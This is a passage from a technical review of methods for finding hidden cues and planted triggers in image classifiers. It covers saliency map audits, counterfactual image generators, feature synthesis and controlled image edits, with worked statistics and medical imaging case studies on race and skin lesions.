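Checking the highest-scoring images may work even when the trigger is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 images contain the trigger, the AUROC is 97%, and the scores of images with and without it follow bell curves of equal width. Opening the 100 or so highest-scoring images would find about six of the ten.

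The other changes were harder to locate. For the printed class number, Grad-CAM did no better than chance, at 53% to 55%, while Integrated Gradients ranged from 42% to 85%. Integrated Gradients did worst on the model that had seen the number on every training image. That model probably behaves oddly on all images without the number, so both kinds of image get similarly high scores. For the missing classes, most results were close to chance.

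Denain and Steinhardt consider their tests easy, because in practice normal models differ in much more than their starting points. They conclude that failing is strong evidence against a method and passing is only weak evidence for it. This is reasonable, except that failing to detect a backdoor from ordinary photographs is weaker evidence, since such photographs give even a faithful map little chance to reveal one.

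### A program that reads the maps

In *Explainer Divergence Scores*, Cardozo and colleagues argue against the pessimists that maps may contain a signal that both similarity measures and people miss. They tested this with Integrated Gradients on two sets of simple computer-generated pictures, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (coloured solids in a room). The cues were a small square in the top-left corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to predict which kind of model produced a map, using maps from 70 models of each kind, and tested it on maps from the other 30. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 50% is equivalent to guessing.

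| Cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, other classes without the cue | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, other classes without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 80% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83% | 69% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 72% | 61% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

For the square in 3dshapes, Adebayo and colleagues' unknown-cue similarity measure was 0.83, which counts as high similarity and therefore as failure. But the classifier made no errors on maps from the same experiment. It even did well on noise, which has no location that averaging could reveal.

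Still, the result is weaker evidence about unknown cues than the paper's title suggests. The classifier was trained on 140 labelled models and tested on the same cue. Denain and Steinhardt's audit needed only normal models, and the participants in Adebayo and colleagues' user study had no such training. A developer would already have to know the cue to train 70 models on it. A fairer test would be to train the classifier on models that rely on squares and stripes, then check whether it recognises models that rely on noise.

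It is also unclear what the classifier detected. Cardozo and colleagues made artificial ideal maps, which marked the stripe or its usual place when that mattered and the shape otherwise. On images of other classes without the stripe, the classifier could only guess from these maps (49%), because a perfect map of such an image contains nothing unusual. It did better with real maps of these images, reaching 100% for the square in 3dshapes. So it must have used something besides the location of the evidence, perhaps a texture that the altered training data left in the gradients. That could warn a developer of a problem, but it wouldn't show where to look.

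### Reference models, alignment and chance

Comparing a suspect model with reference models depends on what they have in common. Reference models trained on the same data as the suspect probably learned the same cue, so their maps will look similar to the suspect's. If they were trained on another hospital's data, the maps may differ for many harmless reasons. Balancing solves this for OSCAR's recorded attributes but not for an unnamed cue. The practical choice is to train reference models on data from several sources and look for places where the suspect's map differs from all of theirs.

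The false-alarm rate also depends on the number of reference models. With 12, a normal thirteenth model would look more unusual than all of them about once in 13 tries. Lowering that rate to 5% takes at least 19 references. If a developer tries five independent methods with 12 references, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 33%. When Denain and Steinhardt repeated their audit with two other distance measures, a few methods detected a missing-class model or the blurred-faces model, but luck could easily explain those results.

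Pooling by position requires aligned images. Achara and colleagues matched every brain scan to an atlas of 95 regions. But aligning anatomy can scatter a cue that is fixed to the frame. If a program shifts and rotates each X-ray until the lungs coincide, a timestamp in the corner ends up in a different place each time. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) prepared its LRP maps both in their original position and warped to a standard brain before clustering. Pooling both versions takes little extra work and covers cues fixed to the frame as well as cues fixed to the anatomy.

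Finally, the more regions a search covers, the more will look unusual by chance. With 196 regions and a 5% threshold for each, about 10 will. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of regions, which gives 0.026%. The segment tables use the Holm correction, which is similar but less strict.

For comparisons between models, a permutation test suits overlapping regions better. The developer trains, say, five models with the suspect model's training recipe and five reference models, averages each group's maps and records the largest difference in any region. A program then repeats the averaging and comparison for all 252 ways of dividing the ten models into two groups of five. The chance of the real division giving the largest difference by luck is 1 in 252, however many regions the map has. More images can't replace the extra models, because the quirks of a single training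 run repeat in every map from that model.

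## Editing images to find and confirm a cue

After pooling and comparing maps, a developer may find a corner where the heat is stronger than in any reference model. The suspected cue may not be the cause, since the model may be using something else in that corner, or the heat may come from a quirk of the attribution method. To test the cue, the developer removes it, leaves every other pixel alone and runs the model again. Lapuschkin and colleagues used this test to confirm that the copyright tag on the horse photographs was a cue.

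Editing an irrelevant part of an image also changes a model's output slightly, so each test edit needs a control edit of the same kind and size elsewhere in the same image. Jaheen's lesion-reliance test includes such controls.

### An example with 200 pairs

Suppose 200 photographs that a model labels "horse" carry a small tag. For each one, the developer makes two edited copies. In the first, a program paints over the tag with the surrounding grass. In the second, the control, it paints over an area of the same shape on the other side of the picture. Removing the tag changes the label in 62 photographs, a flip rate of 31%. The control edit changes it in 14, a control rate of 7%.

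| | Control edit changes the label | Control edit leaves the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Removing the tag changes the label** | 8 | 54 |
| **Removing the tag leaves the label** | 6 | 132 |

The difference comes entirely from the 60 photographs in which only one of the two edits changed the label. With $b = 54$, $c = 6$ and $n = 200$, the difference and its 95% confidence interval are

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = 0.24 \pm 0.07.$$

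The tag therefore changes the label in roughly 17% to 31% of these photographs, beyond what any similar edit would do. This interval is too optimistic if the developer picked the tag because it looked suspicious in these same 200 photographs, so the test should use new photographs.

Counting label flips can miss a subtle cue. If "horse" leads the next class by 5 points and the tag accounts for 2 of them, removing the tag doesn't change the label. Measuring the change in the score is more sensitive. Suppose removing the tag lowers the score by 0.3 more on average than the control edit does, and this difference has a standard deviation of 1 across photographs. The 200 pairs then give $0.3 \pm 0.14$, which is clearly above zero even if hardly any labels changed.

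Removing a cue doesn't reveal that the model uses it when another cue is enough on its own, as with the watermark and date stamp. The developer should therefore also paste the tag into photographs that lack it and measure the effect, as Adebayo and colleagues do with their spurious score. A scrambled version of the tag is a good control, because a model may react to any foreign object. A cue such as dimming affects the whole image, so there is no separate region to edit as a control. A colour shift that changes the pixels by the same average amount is a reasonable substitute.

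### What to put in the hole

Many programs fill the removed area with plain grey. Like the covering patch in occlusion, the grey may affect the model more than a faint cue does. The control patch has the same problem, so the comparison is still fair, but large, variable effects from the two patches can easily hide the small difference between them.

Retraining on the filled images brings another problem, which Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed. Imagine a task in which the class is whether an object is on the left or the right. If a program greys out the object, a new model can read the class from the position of the grey area. The researchers write this as

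$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x'),$$

where $I$ is the information that two things share, $x'$ the filled image, $C$ the class and $M$ the mask, meaning the outline of the removed area. The tester wants the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels. The second is the information in the outline. The third cancels it only to the extent that the outline is hard to recover from the filled image, and with a plain grey fill it is easy to recover.

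The leak can be large. On CIFAR-10, a network that received only the outlines reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images. Greying out the tag can cause the same problem. If only horse pictures have the tag and the developer greys it out in those, a grey box now indicates a horse. Greying out the same corner in all pictures avoids this.

Rong and colleagues' method, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours each get a weight of 1/6 and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If the direct neighbours have a brightness of 100 and the diagonal ones 106, the missing pixel gets $\frac{4 \times 100}{6} + \frac{4 \times 106}{12} = 102$. Where missing pixels touch, their values depend on each other, so the program solves for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that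 a network can't recognise the averages.

The researchers ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the highest-scored pixels first and once by removing the lowest-scored pixels first. With a fixed fill and retraining, the two rankings were unrelated (a correlation of −0.01). With the new fill, their correlation was 0.61. Retraining also made much less difference with the new fill, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 between rankings with and without retraining, so the researchers recommend skipping it. Without it, scoring one method took 33 seconds instead of more than an hour.

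These experiments compared attribution methods over whole datasets rather than testing one suspected cue. The fill should still work well for a small mark on an even background. In grass or bone it leaves a smooth blob, which may itself be unlike the model's training images. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so anyone testing a faint mark should reduce it.

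### Race in medical images

Retraining on cropped or filtered images shows whether an area contains enough information to predict the label, but not whether the original model used that area. The new model may learn something that the original ignored.

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) uses both kinds of test. The researchers trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they define as a social category and not a biological one. On chest X-rays the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99, even on data from other hospitals. Radiologists generally believe that nobody can tell a patient's race from such images, so the cue is very subtle.

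The researchers made Grad-CAM maps and had five radiologists look at them. The maps didn't help, because no region stood out consistently. The researchers then covered the marked regions and ran the same network again. According to *Reading Race*, the preprint of the study (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), a program covered the smallest rectangle that contained all pixels above a low threshold in the map. The AUROC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher.

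Much of the evidence therefore lay outside the rectangles. It is less clear how much lay inside them, because the preprint compares the masked X-rays only with the originals. Masking a rectangle of the same size elsewhere might have lowered the AUROC nearly as much.

The other edits tested possible explanations one at a time. The values for the nine squares, the lungs and the 4-by-4 images come from the preprint.

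| Change to the chest X-rays | New training? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the brightest pixels at 60%, to hide bone density | Yes | 0.95 to 0.96 (Black patients) |
| Black out any one of nine squares | Yes | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| Keep only one of the nine squares | Yes | 0.60 to 0.88 |
| Shrink to 160 by 160 pixels or larger | Yes | Above 0.95 |
| Shrink to 4 by 4 pixels | Yes | 0.63 to 0.66 |
| Keep everything except the lungs | No | 0.85 to 0.87 |
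| Keep only the lungs | No | 0.68 to 0.74 |

Blacking out one square at a time rules out a marker in one corner as the whole explanation. The bone test is weaker because, as the researchers acknowledge, some bone may have remained visible.

They also filtered the X-rays by the size of detail. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine texture, and a high-pass filter does the opposite. Networks trained on low-pass images did well until the images were badly degraded. Networks trained on high-pass images did well even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray. The networks can therefore do well with either broad shapes or fine texture alone.

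Blur shows how much the choice between the two tests matters. When the researchers blurred only the test images and kept the old network, the AUROC dropped to between 0.64 and 0.72. But the networks trained on low-pass images had learned to manage without much of the fine detail, so this drop alone doesn't show that the evidence lies there. It shows how much the old network relied on fine detail, not how well a network can learn to do without it. The two kinds of blur may have differed in strength, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

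Finally, the researchers checked what else might reveal a patient's race. Body mass index alone reached an AUROC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65, both far below the networks' results. However, a network trained on data with the same mix of diseases in each group reached only 0.75. Disease may contribute more than the other tests suggest, or the balanced dataset may have been too small to train on.

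The researchers fairly conclude that they could not isolate any feature responsible, but this doesn't mean the maps were wrong. If nearly every part of an X-ray carries some of the evidence, a faithful map need not mark the same place each time.

### Maps that pointed outside the heart

In a similar study of heart scans, the maps and the edits agreed. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) studied why programs that outline the heart in magnetic resonance images work less well for some groups. They trained a network to tell scans of 218 Black people from scans of 218 White people, matched by age and sex, and it was right 95.9% of the time.

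The researchers inspected the Grad-CAM maps of all test images by eye. The hottest area was in the heart in only 6% of the maps. It was elsewhere in the body, for example in the fat under the skin, in 42%, and on image artefacts, such as faint echoes of the skin layer, in 50%. They then trained new networks on two kinds of edited scan.

| Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 95.9% |
| Heart blurred | 91.3% |
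| Cropped tightly around the heart | 55.4% |

Chance is 50%, so the two edits together strongly suggest that most of the information lies outside the heart. Grad-CAM's coarse grid was sufficient here because it only had to show whether the evidence lay inside or outside a large organ.

The result for the cropped images probably understates how informative the heart is. In another experiment, the researchers gave the network only the outlines of the heart chambers, and it was right 74.2% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from the heart's position in the frame, which cropping removes. But the network may also have failed to learn a cue that was in the cropped images, which is a real risk with about 350 people in the training set. Low accuracy after retraining is therefore weaker evidence than high accuracy.

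Lee and colleagues consider differences in body fat a likely cause. They support this by reporting that accuracy fell to 55.4% when they also matched the groups by body mass index. Such a large effect is hard to believe. The groups' average indexes were 26.9 and 28.6, with a spread of about 5 within each group. A difference that small would by itself allow only about 57% accuracy, so removing it shouldn't do so much harm to a classifier that was right 96% of the time. The 55.4% figure is also identical to the one for cropped images, so it may be a mistake.

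It is also unclear whether the race classifier used the artefacts. The White participants' scans happened to be older on average, and the artefacts may have changed over the years. The researchers matched the scan years and found no change in the bias of the outlining programs, but that doesn't settle the question for the classifier.

Training outlining programs on cropped scans also reduced the gap in quality between the groups, but did not eliminate it.

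### Generating images that change the prediction

All these edits start with a developer suspecting that a place or property in the image matters. A developer without a suspicion can have a program generate edits that change the classifier's output. The edited image is called a counterfactual image, and unlike a saliency map, it can show what changes as well as where.

StylEx does this with a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic image. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, applied it to eight medical classifiers. The procedure has four steps:

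1. Train the generator to reproduce the images on which the classifier was trained. It incurs a penalty if a copy looks different from the original, and another if the classifier responds to the copy differently.
2. Raise and lower the generator's internal settings one at a time, and record how the classifier's output changes.
3. Keep the settings that often move the output by more than 0.15, and drop those that push it in inconsistent directions.
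4. Show experts pairs of images that differ in a single setting.

The second penalty matters most for subtle cues. Without it, the generator could leave out a detail that the classifier depends on but that hardly affects how the image looks.

The experts were a panel of engineers, social scientists and doctors. The doctors described what had changed in each pair, and the whole panel discussed why it might matter.

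| Classifier | Change that raised its output | The panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract, from a photograph of the eye | Spokes in the lens, dimmer red reflex | Known signs |
| Low haemoglobin, from a photograph of the eye | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Probably a stand-in for being female |
| High blood sugar, from a photograph of the eye | Paler edge of the eyelid | Perhaps a gland disease that is common in diabetes |
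| Male sex, from a photograph of the retina | More visible blood vessels behind the retina | Opposite to earlier research, perhaps specific to the dataset |
| Black race, from a chest X-ray | More conspicuous bones | Cause unknown |

A saliency map can show where a cue is without identifying it. Even perfect maps for the haemoglobin and blood-sugar classifiers could both highlight the rim of the eye, and a viewer couldn't tell that one classifier had picked up eyeliner and the other a pale eyelid, which is perhaps a sign of disease.

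The result for bones can be consistent with that of Gichoya and colleagues, whose networks still recognised race after the brightest pixels had been capped. One classifier may respond to bones when they are visible, while another, trained without them, finds enough evidence elsewhere.

Some of the findings are less certain than the table suggests. The chest X-ray classifier for general abnormality responded to exposure, which the panel linked to the portable machines used for sicker patients. But the paper describes the change as overexposure in one place and underexposure in another. Another setting moved the collarbones in the race classifier's X-rays, and the effect was the reverse of what the panel expected from how hospitals take these images. The panel then suggested that the dataset had an unusual mix of patients. Experts can explain almost any change, so their explanations need separate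 testing, and Lang and colleagues present them only as hypotheses.

The method also works best on accurate classifiers. The researchers aimed for an AUROC of about 0.8 or more, but four of the eight classifiers fell short, and the one for high blood sugar reached only 0.70. In some cases the experts could see that something had changed but couldn't describe it. Large changes to a setting sometimes produced unrealistic images. The generator needs a lot of data and computing power, and it works poorly on images whose background, angle and distance vary, such as ordinary photographs of skin.

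### An audit of five skin-lesion classifiers

In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined five programs for recognising melanoma in skin photographs, two of them smartphone apps. In their preprint, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, they argue that saliency maps are poorly suited to examining such programs, because signs such as colour and pigment pattern overlap or spread across the whole image.

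The researchers' generator makes two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier labels benign and one that it labels malignant. Comparing these two is safer than comparing either with the original, because any defect the generator adds to both, such as slightly smoother skin, cancels out. The researchers also changed an existing method so that the generator learns not to change anything that doesn't affect the classifier's output. They trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two image collections.

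Two dermatologists then independently examined thousands of these pairs, without knowing which version was which, and noted every difference they saw. Darker pigment in the lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier. It nearly always pushed the output towards melanoma, as it would for a dermatologist, except when one classifier was applied to magnified images of a kind absent from its training data. The dermatologists also noted differences in the texture of the skin around the lesion and in the colour balance of the photograph. Both are subtle, spread-out cues, the kind that saliency maps handle worst, and neither has an obvious connection with cancer.

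Blinding and the use of two experts make this the most careful search of its kind described here. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that it is still biased against subtle cues. They judge a cue's importance by how often the dermatologists noticed it, so a change that strongly affects the classifier but is hard to see gets a low count. They also discarded image pairs that failed to change the classifier's decision or had visible defects. This is sensible quality control, but it may remove images that depend on a cue the generator can't draw.

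### Synthesising a trigger without any examples

Counterfactual images start from real ones, while feature synthesis builds the cue from scratch. The simplest version starts with a patch of random pixels, pastes it into many images and keeps adjusting it to raise the score of a chosen class. The developer has to choose the class but doesn't need an image that contains the cue.

Besides testing saliency maps on planted triggers, Casper and colleagues tested nine synthesis methods on 12 triggers. Four were the patches described earlier, and four were styles, which repaint the whole image in a texture such as wood grain or jaguar fur. The last four were everyday objects, such as a fork, that already appeared in some of the photographs. For each method, 100 people looked at the synthesised pictures and tried to pick the real trigger from eight options.

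No single method led people to the right answer more than half the time. People chose from eight options, so even a score of 50% would mean that only about 43% had recognised the trigger and the other correct answers were lucky guesses. A developer searching for an unknown cue has no such list to choose from. Showing people the pictures from all nine methods together gave the best result, but not by a significant margin.

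No method helped people find the style triggers, although most of these triggers worked on the network at least 96% of the time. This failure matters for subtle cues because a style, like blur or a colour cast, is spread over the whole picture. Tiny triggers may be easier to find. TABOR, one of the weakest methods in this comparison, recovered triggers of only a few pixels in its creators' earlier tests but had trouble with larger ones. A ranking based on large patches and styles may therefore understate how well it works on small marks.

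Synthesised pictures can also mislead. Casper and colleagues warn that a patch may affect the network through a hidden pattern in its pixels while people focus on what it resembles. One of their two new methods, SNAFUE, is meant to avoid this problem. It uses the synthesised patch only to search for natural images that the network represents in a similar way, then pastes those images into other pictures to see whether they fool the network too.

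### Discovering concepts and describing them in words

Concept discovery looks for cues inside the network. A program cuts many images into patches, records the network's internal response to each and looks for a small set of patterns that together reproduce these responses. It then shows the patches whose responses contain each pattern most strongly. Unlike with TCAV, the developer sees the examples first and names the concept afterwards. To test whether the prediction depends on a pattern, the developer removes it from the network's internal response and measures how much the score changes.

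The program should look for patterns across many neurons. Casper and colleagues synthesised pictures for the ten neurons most closely linked to a class, and people found the trigger less often with these than with pictures synthesised for the class score. The researchers suspect that the network spreads a feature over several neurons, and that single neurons often also respond to irrelevant things.

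Showing patches helps when the cue is something like a logo or a fur texture. If the cue is a faint mark, the developer may see twenty patches of ordinary lung and not be able to tell what they share. Small patches also can't show cues that depend on the whole picture, such as overall brightness.

A vision-language model, which connects images with text, could do some of the naming. For example, it could describe the images with the highest and lowest scores, and a program could compare how often each word appears in the two groups. Casper and colleagues tried CLIP, an early model of this kind, in place of their human participants, and it was worse than they were at matching the synthesised pictures to the triggers. CLIP dates from 2021, and current models would probably do better. But a model can only describe what it detects, and a description such as "chest X-ray, slightly rotated" will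 not mention a mark 5 grey levels darker than its surroundings.

### What a generator can miss or invent

A generator is likely to lose tiny details first. Leaving out a 12-pixel square that is 5 grey levels too dark adds only about 0.014 grey levels to the average error of a 224-pixel image, so training a generator only to make accurate copies barely penalizes the omission. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, usually add noise to a photograph before editing it, and this noise can erase a faint mark as it does in SmoothGrad. Many also work on a compressed version of the image in which each cell stands for 8 by 8 pixels.

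A simple check is to have the generator copy real images without changing them, and run the classifier on the copies. If images with the tag score 0.9 on average and their copies score 0.6, the generator has lost something the classifier uses, and no counterfactual will reveal it.

Generators can also change several things at once. In real photographs, eyeliner and mascara often appear together, so a single generator setting may control both. The pair of images then can't show which one the classifier uses. Researchers can test the two separately by painting each onto real photographs without the other.

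The hardest error to notice is an invented cue. Pixel changes too faint to see can alter a classifier's output. A generator trained to alter the output may learn to add such a faint pattern along with a visible change that has no effect, and an expert would then report the visible change as the cue. To guard against this, the developer can repeat the visible change by other means, such as ordinary photo-editing software, on real images that the generator has not altered. If the visible change does affect the output, the paired test with its control edits will show the effect there too.
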